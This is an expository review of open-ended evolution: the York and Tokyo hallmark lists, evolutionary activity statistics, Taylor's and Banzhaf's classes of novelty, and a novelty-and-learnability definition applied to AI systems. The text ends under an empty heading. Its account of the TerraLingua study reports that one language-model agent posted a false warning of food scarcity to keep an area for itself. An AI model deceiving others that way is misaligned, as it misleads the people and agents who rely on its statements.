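# Hallmarks of open-ended evolution and their use in judging AI systems

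## The hallmarks listed after the York workshop

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new organisms, adaptations or complexity instead of reaching a lasting standstill. The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry to learn how life works. Their model for open-ended evolution is the biosphere, which still produces new species after some four billion years. The broader term "open-endedness" covers the same property in any system, evolutionary or not. AI researchers have adopted it for programs meant to keep making discoveries.

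Open-ended evolution has proved hard to produce on a computer. The best-known early attempt is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its organisms were small programs that copied themselves, with mutations. Ray gave them no goal, and programs that copied themselves well became more common. New kinds of program appeared for a while, but in each run the only changes that kept appearing were eventually ones that made no difference to survival.

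*Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) reports on a workshop held at the University of York in July 2015. The participants did not agree on a definition of open-ended evolution, but they reached two conclusions. First, there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution, so anyone who claims to have found it should say which kind. Second, researchers should distinguish hallmarks from mechanisms. A hallmark is an observable sign that a system is undergoing some kind of open-ended evolution. A mechanism is a hypothesised cause or necessary condition that explains why the hallmark appears. For instance, a very large population may well be necessary, but it is not a hallmark, because a large population can stagnate.

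### The list

The workshop's list has six entries, four under adaptive novelty and two under growing complexity:

- Ongoing generation of new adaptations. In a long-running laboratory experiment led by Richard Lenski, populations of the bacterium *E. coli* keep getting fitter, and one produced a type so different that it amounted to a new species.
- Ongoing generation of new kinds of entities. Molecules join into larger structures, which join into larger ones again, each with properties its parts lacked. Self-assembly alone can do this, so the new properties need not be adaptations.
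- Ongoing major transitions. In a major transition, things that used to reproduce on their own become parts of a larger whole that reproduces, and can no longer do it alone. Cells went through one when they became parts of multicellular bodies.
- Ongoing evolution of evolvability, meaning changes in the ability to evolve. The origin of the genetic code is an example.
- Ongoing growth in the complexity of entities. The most complex ones count here, not the average, so bacteria can stay simple without spoiling the trend. Packard, Bedau and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Evolution and Open-Endedness*, give the example of simulated game players that evolve longer and longer memories as they compete.
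- Ongoing growth in the complexity of interactions. A food web can become more tangled even if the species in it stay as they were.

Every hallmark on the list includes the word "ongoing", so a single new adaptation or major transition does not count as open-ended evolution. Taylor and colleagues grant that documenting one major transition in an artificial system would be a real achievement. But a system that produces one and then stops has stalled as Tierra did, though at a later stage.

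Some of the listed hallmarks are also mechanisms. If major transitions keep happening, that is a kind of open-ended evolution. But a transition also makes new adaptations possible. Organs, for example, could not evolve until there were bodies. So the same event can be a sign of one kind of open-endedness and part of the explanation of another. The genetic code and evolvability in general also have this double role. The overlap is untidy but harmless if whoever cites a transition makes clear whether they are citing it as a sign or as an explanation.

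Growing complexity is a more contentious hallmark. Alastair Channon, who works on artificial life at Keele University, questioned at York whether it belongs on the list. If growth in complexity is part of what "open-ended" means, researchers can no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow. That seems right as a point about method, and the workshop's pluralism partly addresses it, because researchers can study the first hallmark without assuming the fifth.

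A system can also show a hallmark because its designer built it in. Novelty search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. It will produce new behaviours for as long as the system can generate them, but we learn little from this about how nature produces novelty without such a rule.

### Measuring new adaptations

The first hallmark has the most developed measure, a set of "evolutionary activity statistics" that Mark Bedau and Norman Packard began working on in the early 1990s. The statistics are based on the idea that important innovations stay in use. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) explains this idea as follows.

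The experimenter first chooses which components to count, such as genes, whole genotypes, species or larger groups. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists and is zero while it is absent. The sum of all the counters at time t is the total activity, A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t). The number of components present is the diversity, D(t), and A(t)/D(t) is the mean activity. New activity is the sum of the counters of components that have only just lasted long enough to count as adaptations, divided by D(t).

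For example, a simulation might have ten snapshots, with gene A present in all ten, gene B from the seventh onwards, and gene C only in the first five. At the tenth snapshot, A has a score of 10, B has 4, and C has dropped to 0. Total activity is 14, diversity is 2, and mean activity is 7.

Some genes, though, can persist for a long time by luck, without doing anything useful. To allow for this, researchers run a neutral "shadow" alongside the real system. Each birth in the real run triggers a birth in the shadow, from a parent picked at random, and each death triggers a random death. Being good at surviving makes no difference in the shadow, so the activity that builds up there is what chance alone would produce.

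Channon's later version restarts the shadow from the real population after every snapshot and does the subtraction separately for each component. Suppose the shadow still held gene A at four of its ten snapshots and gene B at three of its four. A's score falls from 10 to 6 and B's from 4 to 1. If the threshold for an adaptation is 2, A has passed it and B has not. A counts toward new activity when it first crosses the threshold. If its score is 3 at that moment and two genes are present, new activity is 3/2 = 1.5.

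Bedau and colleagues sorted evolving systems into three classes by the long-run trends in these numbers. Class 1 systems show no adaptive activity, and class 2 systems show a bounded amount. In class 3, the proposed mark of open-ended evolution, new activity appears steadily and total activity grows without bound.

The fossil record falls into class 3. The data covered 7,111 families of organisms in one collection and 3,358 families of marine animals in another, over the roughly 540 million years since the Cambrian period began. The paper used no shadow for the fossil data, arguing that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a fossil, so appearing in the record is evidence of adaptation. This is plausible, but it means that the fossil record, the standard that artificial systems fail to meet, faced an easier test than they do. The paper also acknowledges that recent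 rocks are better sampled than old ones, which exaggerates any rise in diversity.

In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1998) measured cumulative activity in Evita, a world of self-copying programs much like Tierra, and in Bugs, a world of simple agents on a grid. Cumulative activity kept rising in the fossil record but not in either model. Nobody had run the analysis on Tierra itself at that point, so the evidence about Tierra remains the stasis that observers saw.

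The exception is Geb, the subject of *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006). Geb's agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with a small neural network that grows according to its genes. They can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. Channon wrote no fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on what the other agents do, and they are evolving too. Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Channon then criticized the test, mainly because a shadow that is never restarted drifts away from the population it is meant to mirror. He repaired the test by restarting the shadow, and Geb passed again. The researchers Andrew Stout and Lee Spector later tried to make systems that no one would call lifelike pass the repaired test, such as populations under random drift or with a fitness function that changed at intervals,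 but none did.

Geb's weak point is that its agents' behaviour becomes harder and harder to interpret. Early on, observers could recognise following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking, but later the case for continued novelty depends on the statistics.

### An endless series of trivial adaptations

A system can meet the first hallmark, taken literally, without anything of interest happening. Channon's own counterexample at York was a population of variable-length bit strings (rows of zeros and ones) in an environment that favours longer strings. A string of 101 bits beats one of 100, one of 102 beats that, and so on until the memory runs out. Each step counts as a new adaptation, so the population meets the hallmark just by growing longer strings.

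Channon's remedy was to require a sustained increase in accumulated adaptive success as well. This works if the components are whole strings, because each winner soon gives way to a longer one, its counter resets to zero, and the total does not keep growing. It works less well if the components are positions in the string. Position 100 stays in use permanently once every string has it, further positions keep arriving, and the raw total rises indefinitely. The shadow offsets part of this rise, because a position that all strings share also survives random selection and so earns no further credit. Still, the result depends heavily on what the experimenter chooses to count as a component before the run.

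That dependence is the standard complaint about activity statistics. David Ackley, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, argued at York that a method with components fixed in advance cannot detect a major transition, because a transition produces kinds of components that were not on the list. Bedau and colleagues had anticipated this objection but thought it might matter less in practice, because counts of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life arose, even if no one was counting bodies. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, add that counts would also not detect a component taking on a new function while keeping the same label.

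Most of the systems discussed at York showed adaptations that were new only within a class of possibilities known beforehand. Taylor and colleagues call these adaptations quantitatively new, and admit that they lack clear criteria for qualitative novelty. Wolfgang Banzhaf proposed sorting novelties by whether the existing model of a system can still describe them.

### What "ongoing" can mean in a finite world

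Bedau and colleagues define a quantity f(t) as unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by t, does not tend to zero as t goes to infinity. No finite experiment can establish such a limit. The definition is also stricter than it looks, because it counts a quantity that grows like the logarithm of time as bounded. Such a quantity eventually passes any ceiling, but its value divided by t tends to zero.

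The York participants chose the word "ongoing" over "perpetual" partly for this reason. In practice, researchers can test whether a curve with a ceiling or one without fits the data better. Others have done this for the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, and the unbounded curve fit better. Researchers can also report only that a measure rose for a given number of generations. Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex suggested assuming by default that artificial systems are unbounded and merely need more time and room, then looking for reasons why they might not be. Others at the workshop thought these systems lacked something essential. Tierra's history seems to support their view, though a larger and longer run could in principle always prove them wrong.

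Ackley's reply to the problem is indefinite scalability. Every computer has finite memory, so every measure of diversity or complexity will eventually hit a ceiling. Suppose that diversity levels off at 200 components. The experimenter doubles the size of the world, and diversity levels off at 300. After another doubling, it reaches 400. If each increase in the physical limits raises the ceiling, with no end to the series and no substantial redesign, the system is indefinitely scalable, and each ceiling is due to the hardware. If the ceiling stays at 200 whatever the size of the world, the limit is in the evolutionary process itself. The original difficulty remains, since nobody can enlarge a world infinitely many times. But the proposal replaces a question about infinite time with an experiment that someone can run, and it distinguishes hardware limits from evolutionary ones, which look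 identical in a single run.

Ackley and the biologist Guillaume Beslon both considered major transitions the most important part of open-endedness, but argued that they cannot go on forever in a finite world. Each transition combines smaller individuals into larger ones, which are fewer and live more slowly. If transitions continued long enough, the population would shrink to a single individual that never dies. Beslon thought problems would arise well before that, because useful mutations are less likely to spread through a small population. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the idea, held that the known transitions were historical accidents and that there may be no more.

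If this argument is right, Earth may meet the first hallmark but not the third. Ackley concluded that models must be indefinitely scalable, so that there is always room for another level. The argument may also be a reason not to treat transitions as the test of open-endedness, which the workshop's pluralism allows.

### The Tokyo revision

The York list was meant to change, and Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) revised it in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*. They point out how much its six entries overlap. For example, a new kind of entity may exist only because it has a new adaptation, and if it is also more complex than its ancestors, its appearance falls under three entries. After a 2018 workshop in Tokyo, they replaced the six entries with four "Tokyo categories": interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, evolution of evolvability, major transitions, and semantic evolution.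 Semantic evolution is new and covers changes in meaning, as when users of a photo-sharing site keep combining old tags into new ones. The other three come from the York list, with new adaptations, new entities and both kinds of complexity merged into the first category.

The merger removed the double counting but required the word "interesting", which Packard and colleagues call vague and subjective. They needed the word because of cases like a model by Arend Hintze, which keeps producing new entities that are statistically much the same. They also disagreed about whether the four categories were the best ones.

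Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, gives the word a definite sense. A new kind of entity is interesting if it contains a new component whose activity, after subtraction of the shadow, exceeds the threshold. Anything that is fascinating but useless to its owner drops out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the raw total activity, and stop if it levels off.
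2. Build the restarting shadow and subtract it.
3. Check that new activity stays positive while the total and the median both grow without bound.
4. Enlarge the world repeatedly and see whether diversity and complexity reach higher ceilings.
5. Work out how fast complexity rises as the world grows.

Only Geb had reached step 4 when Channon wrote, and step 5 shows that this may be a small achievement. Geb's complexity rises with the logarithm of its limits. Channon extrapolated that a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would produce individuals with fewer than 60 active genes, whereas a nematode worm has about 20,000 genes. So a system can meet every condition for being open-ended and still have no realistic chance of producing anything like an animal.

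Subtracting the shadow changed the result of a recent trial. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied steps 1 to 3 to the Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents with heritable traits such as speed and lifespan eat one another on a grid. They counted each value of a trait as a gene and ran the program 20 times for two million steps. The raw total seemed to grow without bound in 8 runs, levelled off in 4 and was unclear in 8. After they subtracted the shadow, no run passed. Normalised activity was bounded or falling in all 20, and new activity was zero most of the time. The program does produce branches that look like species, so the runs may have failed because genes were used as the components, and a test on species could give a different result. They also classified the runs by eye, which matters little for a result as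 clear as zero out of 20 but makes the count of 8 runs with unbounded growth less reliable.

### A colony of language models

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looks for such signs in a population of AI agents. Twenty agents, each controlled by a language model (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1), start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 steps, and can talk, share or steal energy, and reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's personality traits with small mutations. Agents can also write short texts, called artifacts, and leave them for others to read, edit or destroy. The model's parameters never change, so any culture that accumulates must be stored mostly in these texts.

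Because a run can leave thousands of artifacts, the researchers had other language models, from Anthropic's Claude family, read the logs afterwards. This "AI Anthropologist" labels behaviour, scores each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written earlier, and reconstructs which artifacts descend from which. It has no influence on the colony. There were eight conditions with five runs each, and a run stopped at 3,000 steps or when everyone was dead. The averages for six of the conditions were:

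| Condition | Difference from the core set-up | Survival (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | none | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Creative | prompt urges creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| No motivation | prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Long memory | agents see 20 past steps, not one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | plentiful food and 20 past steps | 419 | 3.70 |
| Inert | agents cannot perceive existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

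Agents told to be creative wrote a lot, neglected to eat or reproduce, and died out. In the core condition, some artifacts built on one another. Notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a master plan that drew on other agents' food maps. Elsewhere, after a series of texts ordering everyone to report to a command hub, others responded with manifestos for freedom, and then the orders reappeared. One agent posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south to keep the area for itself.

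Of the York hallmarks, this looks most like new adaptations and more complex interactions. The inert condition is closest to a shadow, because it removes the culture but leaves the agents unchanged. Agents who could read one another's texts wrote about 60 per cent more of them and showed more altruism and specialisation, so the artifacts clearly affected behaviour. It is much less clear whether the artifacts were adaptations, because the colonies that could not read them lived longest. The researchers attributed this to a lighter cognitive load.

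The agents' model was also trained on human writing, which includes many protocols and manifestos, so a colony that produces one may be reproducing what the model learned more than inventing something new. Taylor and colleagues had noted a similar complication with the photo-sharing site, where human users supply the new tags. In addition, 3,000 steps is only thirty full lifetimes, and the average core colony lasted about seventeen lifetimes, which is too short to distinguish an ongoing process from an early burst of activity like Tierra's.

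## Exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty

Banzhaf, a computer scientist, argued at York that novelty only makes sense relative to a model of the system. According to Taylor and colleagues, his talk distinguished variation, which the model can already describe, from innovation, which changes the model, and emergence, which changes the meta-model, a description of the kinds of things a model can contain. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) sets out the full scheme.

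Tim Taylor, the York report's lead author, later renamed the types in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018, final version 2019). Variation became exploratory novelty, innovation became expansive novelty and emergence became transformational novelty. Taylor changed the names because people already used "innovation" and "emergence" in too many senses. Taylor also tied the types to York's first hallmark, defining exploratory open-endedness, for instance, as the ongoing production of adaptive exploratory novelties. Banzhaf's types do not require a novelty to be adaptive.

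The new names echo those of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who had divided creativity into exploratory, combinational and transformational. Taylor says in a footnote that the two sets of terms fit closely but, as *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) points out, does not elaborate. Taylor's expansive novelty matches Boden's combinational creativity only loosely. Combinational creativity joins features of existing things, yet Taylor gives recombining existing components as an example of exploratory novelty. Boden was also classifying processes, and several processes can lead to the same result.

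### Model and meta-model

A model describes a system's behaviour, and its meta-model lists the concepts available for building such models. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a diagram of the Krebs cycle, a series of reactions by which cells extract energy from food. The diagram is a model, and its meta-model contains "reaction", "metabolite" and "enzyme", which can also describe other pathways. The choice of concepts limits what any model can cover. For example, a model built from ordinary differential equations for chemical concentrations cannot show where the molecules are, but one built from individual agents and rules can.

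Taylor illustrates the three classes with virtual creatures, simulated animals whose bodies and movements evolve. Suppose they have only slithered so far, and the meta-model contains the concept of forward movement on land. A creature then appears with longer limbs than any before it. The model already has a value for limb length, so the novelty is exploratory. Next, a creature walks on legs. The model has to change, but walking is another case of forward movement on land, so the novelty is expansive. Finally, a creature flies. The meta-model has no concept for flight, so the novelty is transformational.

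Taylor calls these only "potential" examples, because a different meta-model would give different verdicts:

| Concept of movement in the meta-model | First walking creature | First flying creature |
|---|---|---|
| Slithering | transformational | transformational |
| Forward movement on land | expansive | transformational |
| Movement of any kind | expansive | expansive |

The creatures are the same in every row. The classification also depends on the choice of model. If someone writes the model after watching the whole run, it will already include walking and flying, so both events will count as exploratory.

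### Whether a second major transition counts

Banzhaf and colleagues judge each novelty against the current model and meta-model, which grow as new things appear. Taylor disagrees with this choice of model. On Taylor's reading, it means that only the first major transition can be transformational, because the concept of a major transition is then added to the meta-model.

Banzhaf and colleagues list every level of organisation separately in their meta-model. When single cells first form a multicellular organism, that is emergence, but when another lineage of cells does the same later, it is only innovation because the level already exists. When multicellular organisms first combine into a colony that counts as an entity in its own right, that is emergence again because the colony is a new level.

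Taylor would call all three events transformational, because he judges novelty against the model that applied when the system started. He argues that a major transition opens up new possibilities every time it happens, so there is no reason to give the label only to the first. He compares this with Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history.

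Ongoing emergence requires an endless supply of new concepts under Banzhaf's rule, but under Taylor's a system could repeat one kind of transition in lineage after lineage. However, if the initial meta-model has no concept of flight, it cannot describe a slightly longer wing either, so under Taylor's rule every later change in wing length would seem to be transformational. Taylor could reply that a longer wing opens up nothing new, but then whether a novelty is transformational would depend mainly on whether it opens up new possibilities, and little on the initial meta-model.

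### Whether exploration alone can be open-ended

Researchers also disagree about whether a system that produces only exploratory novelty can be open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues say it cannot, because any dynamical system normally produces such novelty, which they call variation. A car, for example, goes through many events, but none of them changes the number or kinds of its parts. Their definition requires an open-ended system to keep producing innovation or emergence.

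Taylor says that evolution can be open-ended even in a finite space, because the space can be too large to exhaust. For example, a string of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values. A population that had tested a billion new strings every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10²⁷.

This argument relies on a distinction from Banzhaf and colleagues between theoretical and effective open-endedness. A theoretically open-ended system can produce open-ended events forever, while an effectively open-ended one can produce enough of them for practical purposes but might eventually run out. They conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts is theoretically open-ended, for much the same reason that Ackley and Beslon gave at York. If ten entities combine into one at each level, an individual six levels up contains a million basic entities. Banzhaf and colleagues consider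 the biosphere effectively open-ended for innovation, but leave open whether it is for emergence.

The distinction answers the complaint that a fixed space must run out, which Banzhaf and colleagues make about bit strings. It does not settle the dispute in Taylor's favour, because their main objection is to the kind of novelty, and a car with 10⁹⁰ possible states would still be a car. Taylor's usage is still practical because it provides a term for what most of the systems discussed at York were doing.

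### Why the usual evolutionary processes only explore

Taylor describes evolution as three processes, which in slightly simplified notation are:

1. Generation: p = M(g, cₐ, c_b). The genotype g produces a phenotype p, meaning the organism's body and behaviour. The non-living surroundings cₐ and the other organisms c_b can affect the result.
2. Evaluation: (l, s, m) = E(p, cₐ, c_b). The phenotype and its surroundings determine how long the organism lives (l), when and how often it reproduces (s), and with which mates (m).
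3. Reproduction with variation: g′ = R(p, m), applied on the schedule s. This gives the offspring's genotype g′.

The fixed laws of the world affect all three. If the functions never change and the organisms do not interact, the population climbs to a nearby fitness peak and stops.

A population stuck on a fitness peak may escape to a higher one if the process of mutation (R) or development (M) can itself evolve. But it will still stop moving once every organism has reached the best possible fitness, so evaluation has to keep changing as well. Organisms can cause this by altering their environment or by evolving against one another, as predators and prey do. A species might even start to breed other species, as human farmers do. These processes keep the population moving through the space of possible phenotypes, but Taylor argues that none of them makes the space larger. They therefore lead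 only to exploratory open-endedness.

In Arend Hintze's model, for example, each agent's genome is a list of moves (left, right or forward) that takes it across a grid from the centre. An agent gets points for each square it crosses, but fewer if many others cross the same square. An agent's score therefore depends on the paths the others take. The genomes' complexity, measured by their compressed size, grew exponentially. But Taylor points out in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* that the agents can only ever produce more paths. Each gene stands for one move, and the world has no physics that could give a sequence of moves any further effect.

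The general argument partly assumes its conclusion. If the space contains every phenotype the model can describe, a change in mutation or development can only make different parts of it easier to reach. Taylor also places one of his routes to a larger space within generation, so the size of the space is not fully separate from that process. Still, the argument identifies a limitation of Hintze's model that more mutation and more competition would not have fixed.

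### Where new possibilities come from

Taylor calls his suggestions for the other two kinds of open-endedness "more tentative" because the three equations do not support them. These suggestions have to account for where the additional possibilities come from and how evolution reaches them.

The laws of physics and chemistry allowed flight and vision long before any organism could fly or see. The designer of a digital world can give it similarly rich laws, though those of most artificial-life worlds allow very few possibilities. Alternatively, the digital world can grow as it runs. Taylor, for example, imagines stock-trading software agents that can find new sources of data on the internet.

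An evolving system can reach new possibilities through a component with properties in several domains, such as the mechanical, chemical and electrical. Selection may favour the component for one property, and another may then turn out to be useful. Taylor calls such a component a transdomain bridge, and the novelty it leads to is transformational. If the second property is in the same domain as the first, as with an enzyme that can catalyse more than one reaction, the novelty is expansive.

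Objects in most computer models have only one kind of property, so they cannot form these bridges. *Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (Taylor, 2021) suggests that the nearest equivalent in a world like Tierra would be an instruction that was absent from the first program but later introduced by a mutation, such as one that reads the computer's clock. Evolution in physical hardware has formed such bridges. Its products include an "ear" from Gordon Pask's electrochemical devices and a radio receiver from an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell.

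The other way is non-additive composition, in which the arrangement of parts gives the whole a new function. An algorithm is non-additive because it can do things that no single instruction in it does, whereas batteries joined in series are additive because they only produce a higher voltage. Taylor argues that non-additive systems can lead directly to expansive or transformational novelty. For example, the protein in rhodopsin, a pigment in the eye, consists of ordinary amino acids, but their arrangement lets it hold a light-absorbing molecule and change shape in response to light, which makes vision possible.

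Additive systems can contribute to novelty indirectly. For example, a higher voltage may allow reactions that were impossible before. Segmented bodies may have had a similar history, in that the first segmented animal was perhaps unremarkable, but segmentation later allowed new kinds of movement. Classifying novelties as they happen is therefore risky, because one that looks exploratory at first can turn out to matter much more.

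### Later versions of the scheme

In 2021 Taylor generalised these two routes, proposing that every evolutionary innovation either uses a physical phenomenon that organisms had not used before or creates a new persistent system. To explain the first possibility, he distinguished between the information in a genome, the arrangement of matter it specifies, and what that arrangement does under the laws of physics. A wing, for example, is an arrangement of matter that makes flight possible because of how air flows around it.

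Taylor offers a new list of kinds of innovation for use in building systems. An innovation can change an existing element, as when a different link between genes produces an extra copy of a body part. It can add or remove an element, such as a species in an ecosystem. Or it can create a new level, as multicellular life did. This list does not match the three classes of novelty, because Taylor treats even a change to an existing element as a possible way of expanding the space. The list depends less on the observer's concepts, since it refers to parts of the system. But it needs a general vocabulary for those parts, and Taylor finds none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory. He presents the list as an alternative way to view innovation, not necessarily the best one.

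Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, keep closer to the 2016 scheme. They restate it as three levels: the system, the model and the metamodel. For a set of reacting chemicals, the model might be a set of differential equations, and the metamodel would be the language of calculus. A change in the chemicals is variation, a change in the equations is innovation, and a change in the language is "transformation", their new name for emergence. The name comes from Stepney's *Modelling and measuring open-endedness* (2021). It brings their vocabulary closer to Taylor's, but they still do not count variation as open-ended. They also allow for further kinds of novelty at levels above the metamodel.

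This version helps explain why software rarely produces anything beyond variation. Calculus has no procedure for adding an equation to a set while someone is solving it, and the designers of most programming languages deliberately stop programs from rewriting themselves as they run. Abramsky and colleagues therefore suggest using models and languages that can modify themselves.

### The observer's share in the verdict

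All versions that rely on a meta-model face the objection that they classify descriptions of a system more than the system itself. For example, Banzhaf and colleagues say that a species' extinction is variation if the modeller keeps the species in the model with a population of zero, but can be innovation if the modeller deletes it.

Taylor largely accepts this. He says that when a lineage first flies, the event reveals a "deficiency in the model", because flight was already physically possible. His account of domains leaves the observer somewhat less freedom, since people broadly agree on the difference between a mechanical property and an electrical one. But he acknowledges that how a novelty is classified still depends on which domains the observer recognises.

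The objection can go further, because the source code of a closed simulation is a complete model of it, and relative to the code, everything that happens in the simulation is exploratory. Banzhaf and colleagues answer this by distinguishing an engineering model, which specifies what to build, from a scientific model, which someone makes by observing the program as it runs. They are interested in novelty relative to the scientific model. This seems reasonable, since biologists do not describe the origin of flight in terms of particle physics. But it means that an observer with a poor model will find more transformations than an observer with a good one.

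Whether a new entity has emerged depends on the observer's point of view, and in social systems the observer's categories can also change the system itself. Banzhaf and colleagues give the example of a storm, which in their physical model is only a pattern in the atmosphere. Once the storm meets the legal definition of a hurricane, the government treats it as an entity and releases reconstruction money, which may pay for dykes and canals that reshape the coast.

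No government classifies virtual creatures, so researchers must choose the model and meta-model themselves. If they choose after seeing the result, they could make flight count as a mere variation, or walking as a transformation. They can limit this problem by fixing the model and meta-model before the run, as they can with the choice of components for activity statistics.

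## Novelty and learnability as a test for AI

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. This makes the observer part of the definition, whereas researchers who classify novelty with a meta-model have to limit the observer's influence on the result.

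Their example is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can learn nothing from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them but finds nothing new. A human engineering student finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student but not for the other two.

### The two conditions

A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be designs, proofs, trained agents or anything else. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, artifact T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its expected value. There are two conditions:

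- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However far ahead the observer looks, something further on is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the easier it is to predict any given future one.

Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first displays only random noise. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, so the television is learnable. But every frame comes from the same distribution, so frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 20, and the television fails the novelty condition.

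The other television also shows noise, but someone keeps switching it to a new channel with an arbitrary distribution. Each switch can surprise the observer, but past channels give no information about the next one, so the learnability condition fails. The example must also assume that the channels don't all come from the same random process. Otherwise, a channel ten switches away would be no harder to predict than the next one, and novelty would fail too. A cleaner example, which Hughes and colleagues do not give, is a screen that shows at each step T a random number with mean zero and variance T, independent of all earlier numbers. The expected squared error is 12 for step 12 and 20 for step 20, however much the observer has seen, so the screen always meets the novelty condition but never the learnability condition.

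A single misleading artifact that makes a later one harder to predict breaks the learnability condition, and real research contains many such artifacts. Hughes and colleagues therefore also suggest a weaker version, which requires only that extra history be unlikely to increase the loss.

No observer can watch forever, so the definition also has a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended if the conditions hold for artifacts before τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. The horizon can depend on the observer's memory. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will find them novel and learnable until they start to forget the early ones. They will struggle with the chain rule, for example, if they no longer remember what a derivative is.

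### A coin-tossing score that passes

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin again and again and keeps a running score, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. This is a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1. Hughes and colleagues do not discuss it, but their conditions are easy to check. The best prediction of any future score is the current score, and the expected squared error is the number of tosses in between, T − t:

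- An observer who has seen step 10 has an expected squared error of 2 for step 12 and 10 for step 20, so later scores are harder to predict.
- An observer who has seen step 18 has an expected squared error of only 2 for step 20, so more history helps.

Both conditions hold for any number of tosses. The score is infinitely open-ended by this definition, though it never produces anything of interest.

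Hughes and colleagues' treatment of the noisy television suggests a reply. They do not count randomness that no amount of learning could remove, so the observer could choose a loss that excludes it. For an observer who knows that the coin is fair, all of the error comes from such randomness. With that error subtracted, the loss is zero at every step, and the score fails both the novelty and learnability conditions.

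This works less well for an observer who has to estimate the coin's bias from past tosses. Their estimate adds an error of (T − t)²/t, which better knowledge of the coin would remove. After 10 tosses, this extra error is 0.4 for step 12 and 10 for step 20, but after 18 tosses the error for step 20 falls to about 0.2. So the score passes again, even though the only thing to learn is that the coin is fair.

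The observer could also choose a loss that leaves out scores, which is how Hughes and colleagues intend the loss to be used. A research student reading another lab's papers ignores the font and attends to the methods. But the loss then contains the judgement of what is interesting, much as the word "interesting" does in the Tokyo categories. The observer must also fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, since otherwise they could discard its artifacts and admire their own. That rule is sensible, but it stops the observer from adjusting the loss after noticing that the system is a coin. Meeting both conditions therefore does not seem to be enough for open-endedness in the ordinary sense.

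### Four verdicts

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to three systems they consider open-ended and one kind of system they do not, with humans as the main observers. The classes in the last column of the table are inferred from Taylor's definitions, and neither Taylor nor Hughes and colleagues assigned them.

| System | Artifacts | Verdict | What limits it | Class of novelty (inferred) |
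|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | Successive strategies during training | Open-ended | The rules of a single game | Exploratory |
| AdA, an agent trained on simulated 3D tasks | Saved versions of the agent | Open-ended for about a month of training | The range of tasks and the size of the agent's network | Exploratory for tasks, perhaps expansive for skills |
| POET, an algorithm that evolves terrains together with agents that cross them | Pairs of terrain and agent | Open-ended until the agents can cross every possible terrain | The parameters that describe a terrain | Exploratory for terrains, perhaps expansive for skills |
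| Foundation models, as of 2024 | Outputs | Not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data | A fixed set of training data | Exploratory |

AlphaGo passes the test of novelty and learnability. It plays moves that professionals consider improbable and wins with them. Human players who study its games get better, but later versions of AlphaGo can still beat them. All of this happens within the fixed rules of Go, so Banzhaf and colleagues would call it variation and deny that it is open-ended. Taylor would accept it as exploratory open-endedness. The definition from Hughes and colleagues cannot distinguish a new opening in Go from the invention of a new game, because both can be hard to predict.

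The case for AlphaGo is also informal, because it relies on who wins rather than on measured prediction errors. AlphaGo's strategies cannot improve forever. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and who judged programs by how often they beat it, would find nothing new in AlphaGo's play. An average player would eventually find the play too strange to learn from.

A system can also pass the test without having explored its whole field. Other researchers found simple strategies that beat Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and even amateurs could learn to use them.

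### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

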